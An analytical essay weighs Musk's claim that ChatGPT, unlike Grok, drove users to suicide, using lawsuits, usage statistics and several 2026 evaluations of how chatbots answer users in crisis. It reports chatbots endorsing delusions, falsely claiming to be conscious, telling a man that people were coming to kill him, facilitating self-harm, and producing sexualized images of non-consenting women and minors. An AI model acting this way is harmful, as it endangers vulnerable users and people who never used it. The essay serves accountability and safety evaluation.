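OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o. It replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Gordon died a few weeks later. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after Adam's death. Mathias Habib's family says he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, after the model was removed.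 If they are right, the danger was not limited to GPT-4o.

These changes aren't an admission of fault, since companies improve products for many reasons. California bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence because courts don't want to discourage companies from making them. The state's courts do allow such evidence in strict product liability claims, so the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product may also determine whether juries hear about the changes.

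### The premise in 2025 and now

In September 2025, the evidence available to Musk was a single lawsuit that OpenAI had not yet answered, newspaper reports of the Soelberg killings, and OpenAI's concession about long conversations. That was enough to suspect that ChatGPT had contributed to a suicide, but not to state it as fact, so Musk's "apparently" was about right.

The evidence is stronger now, though it still doesn't prove any single case. The premise doesn't depend on any one family winning. If the chance that ChatGPT made the difference were only one in three for each of the nine suicides, no family would meet the civil standard, but the chance that it made the difference in at least one would be about 97 percent. At one in ten per case, that chance would still be about 61 percent.

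That calculation wrongly treats the nine cases as independent. Two legal groups brought many of them on the same theory, and if a chatbot's words hardly ever tip a person into suicide, all nine are weak. Lawyers also pick the most striking chats to quote. On the other hand, families sue over only some deaths, and many may never look at the chat logs. The farewell to Shamblin is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot's words made no difference in any of these cases. It's reasonable to accept Musk's first premise as probably true, but no court has established it.

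## Whether the lack of known Grok deaths shows that Grok is safer

No known case contradicts Musk's second premise, that nobody has killed themselves because of Grok. As far as news reports show, by early December 2026 no family had sued xAI claiming that talking to Grok led to a suicide. But Grok had so few users when Musk testified that it would probably have had the same record even if it had been as dangerous per user as ChatGPT. The record is stronger evidence now, but Grok could still be twice as dangerous per user as ChatGPT.

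### The search for a death

According to Morgan & Morgan's *Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), as of August 2026 there did not appear to be a widely reported wrongful death suit alleging that Grok had caused a child's suicide. The page covers only children, but the American injury law firm uses it to find clients and invites bereaved parents to call about Grok, so it had strong reason to mention such a suit if it knew of one. The suits that Oregon and Virginia filed that November are over sexual images, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

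Lawyers and reporters have looked at chatbots other than ChatGPT. Families have blamed suicides on Character.AI and Google's Gemini, and in 2023 a Belgian widow blamed her husband's death on a chatbot in a little-known app called Chai. If a family had publicly blamed Grok for a suicide, it would probably have made the news because Musk is so famous.

Grok could have contributed to a death without anyone connecting the two. At the worldwide suicide rate, more than 10,000 of Grok's 117 million monthly users would kill themselves every year even if Grok had no effect. The public would learn that Grok had contributed to a suicide only if a relative got into the person's account, read the chats, saw a connection and told someone.

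The evidence supports only the claim that nobody is known to have died by suicide because of Grok, which is weaker than what Musk said. He didn't use "apparently" in the half of his sentence about Grok, although he could only have been relying on the absence of reports.

### Adam Hourican

The best-documented case of serious harm from talking to Grok happened about a month before Musk testified, but it wasn't public until the BBC reported it in May 2026. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in his fifties who lives alone in Northern Ireland, downloaded Grok out of curiosity. After his cat died in early August 2025, he became "hooked" on the app's Ani, an anime-style companion character with a woman's voice. He was soon spending four to five hours a day talking to Ani, according to dev.ua.

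According to the BBC's report, which Hiru News republished, Ani told Hourican within days that it could feel, and that he could help it reach full consciousness. It claimed to have read xAI's meeting logs and listed people who had supposedly discussed him there. He searched for the names and found they belonged to real people, which he took as proof. Ani also said xAI had hired a company in Northern Ireland to watch him, and the company was real too. After two weeks, Ani said it was fully conscious and could cure cancer, which had killed both his parents.

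One night in mid-August, Ani told Hourican that people were coming to silence him and shut it down. "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now," it said. According to Tangermann, in *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself*, it added details such as a drone's call sign and last position, 300 yards west of his house. At three in the morning, Hourican picked up a hammer and went outside to fight. The street was empty. He came out of the delusion some weeks later, after reading about people who had had similar experiences.

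Hourican recorded many of the conversations and gave them to the BBC, so the evidence of what the chatbot told him is better than in most stories of this kind. It is harder to say how much of his delusion was due to Grok. He had no history of delusions, mania or psychosis, but he was grieving and occasionally smoked cannabis, though he says he had recently cut back. A large drone also did hover over his house for two weeks, and he filmed it. His phone passcode stopped working too, which he says "absolutely fuelled" what followed. xAI did not respond to the BBC. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026), says Grok convinced him he was in danger, but its summary is AI-generated and draws on press coverage, so it isn't independent confirmation.

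Nobody died, so the case doesn't contradict Musk's statement, but it does weaken the inference he drew from it. Hourican told the BBC that if a van had been parked outside, he would have smashed its front window with hammers. Whether a van was there that night had nothing to do with how safe Grok was. With slightly worse luck, someone might have been badly hurt or killed after a chatbot fed a man's paranoia, which is what Suzanne Adams's heirs allege happened with ChatGPT.

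The case also doesn't show that Grok is more dangerous than ChatGPT. The BBC interviewed 14 people who had experienced delusions after using various chatbots. One of them, a neurologist in Japan whom it calls Taka, came to believe that he had a bomb in his backpack. He says ChatGPT confirmed this and told him to leave it in a toilet at Tokyo Station. He later attacked his wife, was arrested, and spent two months in hospital. Taka did more harm than Hourican, but there is less evidence of what his chatbot said, because he shared only some of his logs and they don't include the conversation on the train.

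### The stepfather

One suicide does involve Grok, though in a very different way. In July 2026, the plaintiffs in a proposed class action over sexual images added an allegation that a man had used Grok to make 7,000 sexually explicit pictures of his stepdaughter from a single photograph taken when she was 11. He killed himself in March 2026, after police had discovered the pictures, according to the complaint as described in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026).

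The stepfather most likely killed himself because the police had caught him. Musk was talking about a chatbot that drives a user to suicide, and the complaint doesn't seem to allege that Grok said anything to the stepfather about dying. In a very literal sense he did die because of Grok, since if it had refused to make the pictures, the police might have had nothing to find, and he might still be alive. But by that reasoning, a camera would be the cause of death whenever a man killed himself after the police found his photographs. The stepfather also died six months after the deposition, so his death couldn't have made Musk's statement false when Musk made it.

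A count of suicides might include the man who made the pictures, but it would leave out the girl.

### "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT"

In January 2026, before the deposition became public, Musk made much the same comparison on X, and this time Altman answered him. Musk first commented on a news report about a murder-suicide, writing "This is diabolical" and saying that ChatGPT had "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide!", according to Complex. Under oath four months earlier, he had qualified his comparison with the word "apparently". Soon after the first post, he shared one by DogeDesigner, a cryptocurrency influencer account, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT."

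DogeDesigner had claimed that ChatGPT was linked to nine deaths, five of them involving self-harm. Gizbot's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’* reports that the account gave no source and that Forbes could not verify the figures. The figure of five was plausible, since families had by then sued OpenAI over seven suicides.

Altman replied that nearly a billion people use ChatGPT and that setting guardrails for so many is difficult, according to Reality Tea's *ChatGPT’s Sam Altman Said This About Elon Musk’s Grok & Tesla*. He also said that critics make conflicting demands, Asianet Newsable reported. "It is genuinely hard," he wrote, to protect vulnerable users while letting everyone else benefit.

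The point about scale is a good answer to Musk's warning, because whether to let a relative use ChatGPT depends on the risk to that relative. Nine deaths among 900 million users is one in 100 million, a tiny fraction of the ordinary suicide rate. There are surely more cases than the known ones, and a depressed teenager may face a far higher risk than the average user. Still, nine cases among so many people are little reason to keep a healthy adult away from ChatGPT.

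ChatGPT's large number of users doesn't show that it is safe, however. Altman gave no rate of harm and no comparison with any other chatbot. Having so many users also gives OpenAI more reason to be careful, because a fault that would kill one user of a small company's chatbot could kill dozens of ChatGPT users.

Altman also argued that Musk was a hypocrite. He brought up deaths in crashes involving Autopilot, the driver-assistance system that Musk's company Tesla sells. Altman wrote that he had ridden in a car using it once and thought it "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released". He added, "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions." Briefly's *The gloves are off in the feud* also quotes his closing remark, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far."

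Musk's warning about ChatGPT could still be right even if his own products were unsafe. Altman's Autopilot argument also has the flaw he had just found in Musk's, because a number of deaths means little without the number of miles driven. A single ride adds almost no evidence. Altman's mention of "Grok decisions" is more relevant, at least to Musk's general claim that xAI puts safety first. By then regulators were looking into the sexual images that Grok had produced.

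### How many deaths to expect

The argument about scale can be made more precise with the Poisson formula that researchers have used for construction injuries. Suppose that Grok and ChatGPT are equally dangerous to each user, and let K be the number of suicides that people have publicly blamed on ChatGPT. The expected number for Grok, λ, is then

λ = K × (Grok users ÷ ChatGPT users)

and the chance of seeing none at all is e^−λ. K counts allegations rather than proven cases. This is fair as long as both chatbots get the same treatment, since the formula then predicts how many allegations there should be about Grok.

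K is two for September 2025, counting Adam Raine, whose parents had just sued OpenAI, and Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose case had been in the newspapers. K is nine for December 2026, the number of suicides over which families are known to have sued OpenAI.

User numbers are harder to establish. SpaceX's IPO filings put Grok at 117 million monthly users in March 2026, which Social Media Today calculates is about 21 percent of X's 550 million users. OpenAI claimed about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025 and more than 900 million in 2026. Based on the March figure for Grok, there was one Grok user for every 6 ChatGPT users in September 2025 and one for every 7.7 in late 2026. The first ratio probably overstates Grok's relative use, because Grok may well have had fewer users in 2025 than in March 2026.

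Both ratios also compare Grok's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users. Someone who tries Grok once in March counts toward its total for the month, but someone who tries ChatGPT once counts in only about one week out of four. Subscriptions suggest a wider gap. About 1.9 million people pay for Grok, or 1.6 percent of its users, while about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Five percent of 700 million is 35 million, about 18 times as many as pay for Grok. The Grok figure seems to leave out people who get it through an X subscription. One to 20 is therefore a reasonable low estimate.

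| Date | Grok users to ChatGPT users | Suicides blamed on ChatGPT | Expected for Grok if equally dangerous | Chance of none if equally dangerous | Chance of none if Grok is twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 to 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 72% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 1 to 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 90% | 82% |
| December 2026 | 1 to 7.7 | 9 | 1.17 | 31% | 10% |
| December 2026 | 1 to 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 64% | 41% |

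If Grok was exactly as dangerous as ChatGPT, it had a 72 to 90 percent chance of having no known deaths when Musk testified. Even if it was twice as dangerous, it was more likely than not to have none. Doubling K to four, to allow for deaths that newspapers had reported but nobody had sued over, would still give an equally dangerous Grok a better than even chance of having no known deaths.

The later figures make Musk's inference more reasonable than it was when he drew it, provided that user numbers are a fair guide to how many deaths the public should expect to hear about. At the higher ratio, a Grok as dangerous as ChatGPT should have had about one such case by now, and its chance of having none is less than a third. Someone who initially thought Grok was equally likely to be half as dangerous as ChatGPT or twice as dangerous should have put the chance that Grok was safer at 54 to 62 percent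 on the evidence of September 2025, and at 66 to 85 percent by December 2026.

### What the user numbers leave out

Monthly user counts are a poor guide to how people use the two products. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* describes the 117 million as people who use "Grok's AI features" in a given month. That presumably includes someone who asks Grok under a post on X whether the post is true and then closes the app. The formula counts this person the same as Hourican, who used Grok for four to five hours a day.

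A better comparison would use the number of people who talk to each chatbot about suicide. OpenAI said in the autumn of 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that, with 900 million users, this is more than 1.35 million people every week. xAI doesn't appear to have published a similar figure. If Grok's users were only a third as likely as ChatGPT's to confide such thoughts, the expected number of Grok cases at the higher ratio would fall from 1.17 to 0.39, and the chance of none would rise from 31 to 68 percent.

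Even a service much smaller than ChatGPT can be linked to deaths. Families have blamed Character.AI for the suicides of at least two children, a girl of 13 and a boy of 14. Its users come specifically to talk to characters, often at length. Grok also has companion characters, such as Ani, and if many of its users were as attached to Ani as Hourican was, the lack of any known death would count for more in Grok's favor. There is no public data on how many of the 117 million use Ani, or for how long.

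A user's age affects both the danger and the chance that anyone learns a chatbot was involved. Three of the nine people whose families sued OpenAI over suicides were under 18. Parents who lose a child will often search the child's phone, but when an adult who lived alone dies, there may be nobody who knows they used a chatbot. If Grok's users are older than ChatGPT's, Grok's connection to a death would be more likely to go unnoticed.

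Even when relatives notice, the public may not hear for a long time. At least six of the nine people had already died when Musk gave his deposition, but the public knew of only two of them. The families of the other four sued that November. Hourican survived, had recordings and was willing to talk, but his story still took almost nine months to come out. A suicide involving Grok in the summer of 2026 might not become public until 2027.

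Publicity probably widens the gap. A family that has read about Adam Raine knows to look for ChatGPT on a dead son's laptop, but may never think of Grok. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them psychologically, had gathered 414 cases by the time of the BBC's report. Earlier, when about 165 people had contacted its founder, the cases mainly involved ChatGPT, according to a summary of The Register's *How chatbots are coaching vulnerable users into crisis*. Most cases would involve the most popular chatbot even if all chatbots were equally harmful, though ChatGPT may also be more dangerous.

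Lawyers also affect how many cases become public. Once the two legal groups behind many of the suits against OpenAI had paid for experts and worked out a theory about GPT-4o, another client with a ChatGPT log was cheaper to take on than a first client with a Grok log. Lawyers may have filed some of the nine suits for that reason, which would make ChatGPT look worse relative to Grok than it is. This explanation has become weaker because xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which can afford damages, and by August Morgan & Morgan was advertising for families who blamed Grok for a child's death.

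## How Grok and ChatGPT respond to users in crisis

Researchers can send the same messages, 40 for example, to both Grok and ChatGPT and compare the replies. This comparison isn't affected by ChatGPT having many times as many users, or by families and lawyers knowing to check whether it was involved.

Three studies from 2026 compared how Grok and ChatGPT respond to users in crisis, and in all three a recent OpenAI model did much better than Grok. The gap appears with both delusional and suicidal users. GPT-4o, the older model at issue in many of the lawsuits against OpenAI, also did badly, and the tests don't settle whether it was better or worse than Grok.

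These tests measure only what the chatbots reply, so they can't show that a bad reply would have led to a death. Some use one language model to play the user and another to grade the answers. Researchers often reach the models through an API, which lets a program send messages straight to a model, whereas the public app may add its own instructions and filters. Companies also replace their models every few months, so each result applies to one version.

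### A test from the month of the deposition

The test closest in time to Musk's testimony is *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, September 2025). It compared how six chatbots responded to statements that would legally oblige an American therapist to stop and assess the danger. Four licensed therapists wrote the statements, which included threats of suicide, threats to other people and signs of psychosis. Each model got one message at a time through its API, with no follow-up. Mental health experts then checked whether each reply named the danger, expressed sympathy, encouraged the person to seek help, gave a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invited the person to keep talking.

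Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, came first with an average of 0.88, where 1 would mean that every reply did all five things. Grok and ChatGPT both scored below 0.5, and ChatGPT came second to last. ChatGPT always expressed sympathy and told people to seek help, but it never invited them to say more. Grok usually did invite them to say more, but it never gave a crisis line or any other specific resource. Grok's omission is probably worse for someone about to act, though ChatGPT's might be worse for someone who has never told anyone.

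Shah and colleagues' sample is too small to rank the two chatbots. They report 30 replies per model, but their scores for single behaviors are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that those scores may rest on as few as six replies. It is also unclear which Grok they tested, since they name Grok 3 in the abstract and Grok 4 in the methods section. For ChatGPT they tested GPT-4.1, though most ChatGPT users had GPT-5 by then. So in September 2025 there was no good test evidence that Grok was safer than ChatGPT with people in crisis, and not much that it was more dangerous.

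### Delusions

The most detailed comparison of how the models handle delusions comes from psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London. For *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) first created a long conversation to use as test material. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and talked to ChatGPT running an early version of GPT-5. Over 116 turns, ChatGPT took on a name, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The conversation took place in September 2025, the same month Musk criticized ChatGPT under oath, and it showed that ChatGPT's then newest model could still build up a user's delusion.

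In December 2025 the researchers gave this transcript to five models as if it were each model's own past conversation. They then sent test messages in which Lee asked, for example, whether to stop his psychiatric medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They sent twelve messages to each model three times, once with no history, once after the first 50 turns and once after all 116. They sent four more only with the full history, for a total of 40 replies per model.

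Human raters, who did not know which model wrote each reply, scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several behaviors. The risk score averages four of them: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI, such as that it is conscious. The safety score averages another four: questioning the delusion, showing concern, pointing to outside help, and calming the situation. A reply that fully accepts the delusion (3), adds a good deal to it (2), gives a little advice (1) and makes no claims about the AI (0) would have a risk score of 1.5, about the average for GPT-4o.

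| Model | Maker | Released | Risk (0 is best) | Safety (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

Grok had the worst average on both scores. The study establishes that Grok was worse than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released three weeks after xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast. The differences between Grok, Gemini and GPT-4o were small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't establish that Grok is worse than GPT-4o.

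Conversation length affected the models very differently. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no history and rose to 2.12 with the full transcript. Someone who tested it only on first messages would have thought it fairly cautious. Grok scored 1.65 on a first message, the worst of the five models. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.33 with no history to 0.04 after 50 turns, because it used what Lee had told it as evidence that he was unwell.

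Nicholls and colleagues think Grok went wrong mainly by treating strange messages as invitations to write fiction together. Grok 4.1 Fast produces short reasoning notes before it answers, and in some of the worst cases the notes recorded that the user seemed to be role-playing. Grok never asked whether he was. Its assumption is partly defensible on first messages, because many people do want a ghost story and a single odd message isn't enough to distinguish a novelist from someone in psychosis. That defense weakens as the history gets longer, and Grok's replies did not get significantly safer after 116 turns of Lee's distress. Adam Hourican was not writing fiction when his Grok companion told him that people were coming to kill him.

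The study used one invented man with one delusion, and it usually generated each reply only once. The models also had to continue a conversation that ChatGPT had started. If Grok had written the earlier replies itself, it might have led Lee less far, or further. This objection doesn't apply to the replies generated without any history, and Grok did worst on those too.

### Replaying real conversations

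*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of invented users. The researchers selected 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who said that talking to a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Nearly all the logs came from ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o. For each message in an excerpt, the researchers showed the tested model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then continued from the original log, so the user never reacted to what the tested model had written.

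An OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed a given behavior. There were 16 behaviors, each with its own set of conversations. These are some of the results for Grok and two OpenAI models:

| Share of replies that | Grok 4.20 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| endorse a delusion | 62.3% | 36.7% | 1.2% |
| misrepresent the chatbot as sentient | 66.2% | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| express romantic interest in the user | 71.9% | 50.0% | 21.1% |
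| affirm or praise the user | 76.6% | 88.6% | 61.7% |
| facilitate self-harm | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| discourage self-harm | 37.4% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| facilitate violence | 14.9% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| discourage violence | 20.6% | 7.2% | 51.0% |

The researchers chose conversations in which the behavior had already occurred, so Grok's 62 percent rate of endorsing delusions doesn't apply to its ordinary chats. But Musk has said that AI must not pander to delusions, and on these conversations Grok endorsed them about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had a similar rate to Grok's, endorsing delusions in 61.9 percent of replies.

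Grok praised users less than GPT-4o did, but it endorsed their delusions more. Nicholls and colleagues also found that flattery and accepting a delusion don't reliably occur together. A company could therefore make its chatbot flatter users less, a change they would notice, without fixing its more dangerous tendency to accept delusions.

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing models from different companies because the companies released them at different times. This is a good reason not to compare Grok 4.20 with GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, but it applies only weakly to GPT-5.4, since the version labels of Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 are dated 9 March and 5 March 2026.

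The judge's accuracy is a bigger worry. In earlier checks its ratings matched those of human raters about 78 percent of the time, so it gets roughly one reply in five wrong. Errors on that scale could easily explain the difference between 37.4 and 30.0 percent, but they could hardly explain the difference between 62.3 and 1.2 percent unless they consistently favored OpenAI's model. OpenAI and Google also helped pay for the research. However, the same judge gave GPT-4o poor ratings, and blinded human raters in New York found a similar gap between Grok and a recent OpenAI model.

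Two more studies support the good results for OpenAI's recent models, though neither tested Grok. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations with distressed users, half of whom also had delusions. GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 percent of its turns, compared with 53 to 61 percent for three small models that anyone can download. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a man sliding into psychosis, one for each day of a simulated month. GPT-4o did not suggest that he might have a mental health problem until day 22, while two versions of GPT-5.1 first did so on days 7 and 14.

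Neither version of GPT-5.1 told the man to take a break from the chatbot, even though AI was part of his delusion. GPT-4o did so once, on day 28, and some Claude models did so on most days. OpenAI's newer models detected the problem earlier, but they kept presenting themselves as the man's helper.

### Users who talk about suicide

A model could resist delusions well and still handle suicidal users badly. Musk's remark was about suicide, so how a model handles suicidal users matters more for judging the remark.

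Nicholls and colleagues included only one message about suicide, in which Lee describes leaving his body as a kind of graduation. Both GPT-4o and Grok went along with it. The researchers then had Grok answer five more times to check whether its reply was a fluke. Four of the new replies were also encouraging, and the other hedged. The message is hard to recognize as suicidal because Lee never uses the word suicide, but the 116 earlier turns had given the models warning signs.

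In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm almost twice as often as Grok and never facilitated it. Grok facilitated self-harm more often than GPT-4o, but also discouraged it more often. These results come from the chats of only five or six people.

Grok's best results are also in discouraging harm. It discouraged violence more often than any other model in the study outside the GPT-5.4 family, including all three Claude models, and it discouraged self-harm more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (28.3 percent). But it still didn't discourage the user in most such cases, and it facilitated violence more often than any other model tested. Grok's replies are apparently inconsistent, so a user can't know whether the next one will help or do harm.

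*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest comparison of how Grok and ChatGPT treat suicidal users. The researchers, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, tested chatbots through the interfaces that ordinary customers use. They wrote profiles of six suicidal people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, and had a language model play them in 120 conversations with each chatbot, each 20 turns long. The person was thinking about suicide in half the conversations and had a plan, with a method or a time, in the other half.

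Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviors, including supplying methods, playing down the danger and taking the place of professional care. The researchers call a conversation high-intensity if it contains at least five instances of these behaviors.

| Chatbot | High-intensity conversations, overall | When the user was thinking about suicide | When the user had a plan |
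|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall rate of 35.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 10.0 percent. Grok's rate was closer to those of companion apps. Replika had a rate of 76.7 percent, and three Character.AI characters had rates between 85.0 and 92.5 percent.

Five instances of playing down the danger would be enough for a conversation to count toward this rate, so it doesn't mean that Grok urged people to kill themselves in four conversations out of five. GPT-5.5 also had failures, with at least one harmful behavior in 48.3 percent of its conversations. But when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, which is when a good answer matters most, GPT-5.5's average number of harmful behaviors per conversation fell from 3.0 to 1.3, while Grok's rose from 8.9 to 15.1.

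Grok gave harmful replies even though it usually noticed the danger. By the judge's count, it fully recognized the risk in every conversation about suicidal thoughts and in 70 percent of those about a plan. Better detection alone therefore wouldn't fix the problem. Liao and colleagues can't tell whether the cause lies in Grok's training, in xAI's standing instructions to it or in something else.

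This study also has weaknesses. The simulated users mix English with Singlish, Singapore's colloquial variety, which some models may handle better than others. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but that review didn't test whether GPT-5.4, the judge, applied them correctly. Because OpenAI made the judge, it might also favor replies that sound like OpenAI's, though any such bias didn't stop Claude from beating GPT-5.5. The researchers add that the judge may be more alert when a user talks openly about a plan, which could inflate Grok's increase but would make GPT-5.5's decrease more impressive.

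Grok's rate is about five times GPT-5.5's, and in late 2026 Grok had roughly one user for every 7.7 of ChatGPT's. If these rates held for real users, and Grok's users were as likely as ChatGPT's to confide suicidal thoughts, Grok would have about 64 high-intensity conversations for every 100 in ChatGPT. Both assumptions are shaky, especially the second.

### The app and the API

The New York researchers and *DelusionEval* both accessed the models through an API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) checked how much this matters by running the same 14 scenarios in ChatGPT's own interface and through the API, with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

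GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. One API model's behavior had reversed when it was retested two months later under the same name. Even in ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5.

GPT-4o may therefore have behaved better for ChatGPT's users than it did in the tests, although *DelusionEval* hints that it behaved worse. In the original logs, the chatbot endorsed delusions in 85.4 percent of its replies, but GPT-4o did so in 36.7 percent when it answered the same messages through the API. Part of that drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. They think ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, or its standing instructions, may explain some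 of the rest.

Both studies also used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which may have been milder than the later version that several of the plaintiffs' relatives used. OpenAI made the model warmer and more flattering after the 2024 versions, and only then did reports of delusions become common.

No comparable study has run Grok both ways. This matters less for the newest models, because Liao and colleagues tested the public chatbots and found a wide gap there too. But they used Grok in its default mode, and none of the three studies tested Ani or xAI's other companion characters. The three Character.AI characters all did badly, whether they posed as a friend, a bully or a therapist, so there is little reason to think Ani would do better than plain Grok.

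Very long conversations remain a problem for OpenAI's models too. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which failed to discourage self-harm less often than the other models. When they added 350 more messages of real history before the test conversations, its failure rate rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. This fits OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.2 became safer with more history in the New York study, but the conversation in that study was shorter and more orderly than many real ones.

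### GPT-4o, Grok and the missing lawsuits

Grok's poor test results are compatible with the lack of lawsuits and known deaths, and the likely explanation is that it had fewer users than ChatGPT. Most of the suits over ChatGPT involve GPT-4o or other models of its time, and Grok did roughly as badly as GPT-4o in the tests. Even if Grok was as dangerous to each user as ChatGPT, it could easily have had no known death by December 2026.

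The tests therefore give some support to Musk's complaint about ChatGPT as it was when many of the people in the lawsuits used it, because GPT-4o could go along with a delusion and even with a veiled plan for suicide. The tests do not support the contrast he drew with Grok.

Nicholls and colleagues also argue that xAI has less excuse than OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before many people had heard of chatbots feeding delusions, whereas xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, after months of news coverage and several lawsuits. PC Gamer quoted Nicholls as saying there is "no longer an excuse" for releasing models that reinforce delusions so readily. The comparison is fair but slightly too generous to OpenAI, which was still offering GPT-4o to paying customers when the New York researchers ran their tests in December 2025.

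The New York study got a fair amount of press, including a report in 404 Media, but xAI doesn't appear to have replied to it or to either of the other two studies. A reply could be useful because xAI may have changed Grok since then, or may have better results from its own tests. It could also run *DelusionEval* on its latest model for little money, since the full run for Grok 4.20 cost about $83, including the judge.

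## Sexualized images of people who never used Grok

Musk's count of users' suicides shows which of the two companies is safer only if both do about the same amount of harm to everyone else, and they probably don't. In eleven days around New Year 2026, Grok posted roughly three million sexualized images on X, many of them of women who had never used it.

Leaving those women out discards good evidence about xAI's priorities. Any business has a selfish reason to protect its customers, who can cancel their subscriptions. It has no such reason to protect a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, so how it treats her is a better test of whether it cares about safety when it doesn't profit from it.

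Counting harm to people who never used the chatbot would also mean counting the deaths of Suzanne Adams and the Tumbler Ridge victims against OpenAI. OpenAI's role in those deaths is unproven, but nobody seriously disputes that Grok made sexualized pictures of real women on a huge scale.

### From "spicy" videos to public replies

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that X users were replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was posting images of them in bikinis or lingerie. In August, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A reporter at The Verge chose that setting for a picture of Taylor Swift and got a video of her topless, without having asked for nudity. Consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate.

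All of this happened before Musk's deposition in September, so he could have known by then that Grok was already undressing women.

xAI gave image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025, according to Virginia's complaint as described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. People on X could now have Grok alter a stranger's photograph without that person's permission. Requests soared after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. The New York Times counted about 300,000 images from Grok's account in the nine days before and 4.4 million in the nine days after. Musk's post can't take all the credit, because the editing tool was also new.

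On 3 January, X's safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) quotes part of the statement. The warning was aimed at users and announced no change to Grok. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualized pictures of famous women and minors four days later.

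On 9 January xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, later argued that this "simply made that generation profitable". The limit had some value, since a customer who pays by card is easier to trace. But paying customers could still generate undressed images of anyone, and people who didn't pay could still use the separate Grok app.

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Reuters then had nine reporters give Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and ask for sexualized or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) at the end of the month, a drop small enough to be chance. The new rule did largely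 stop the flood of sexualized images from Grok's public account on X, but the reporters got theirs by asking the chatbot in private.

In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the Reuters finding without dating the tests, so a reader could think Grok had failed them that month. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, may have better evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert, it planned to audit Grok on X in February and March using accounts its researchers controlled, but it doesn't appear to have published the results.

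### How many pictures

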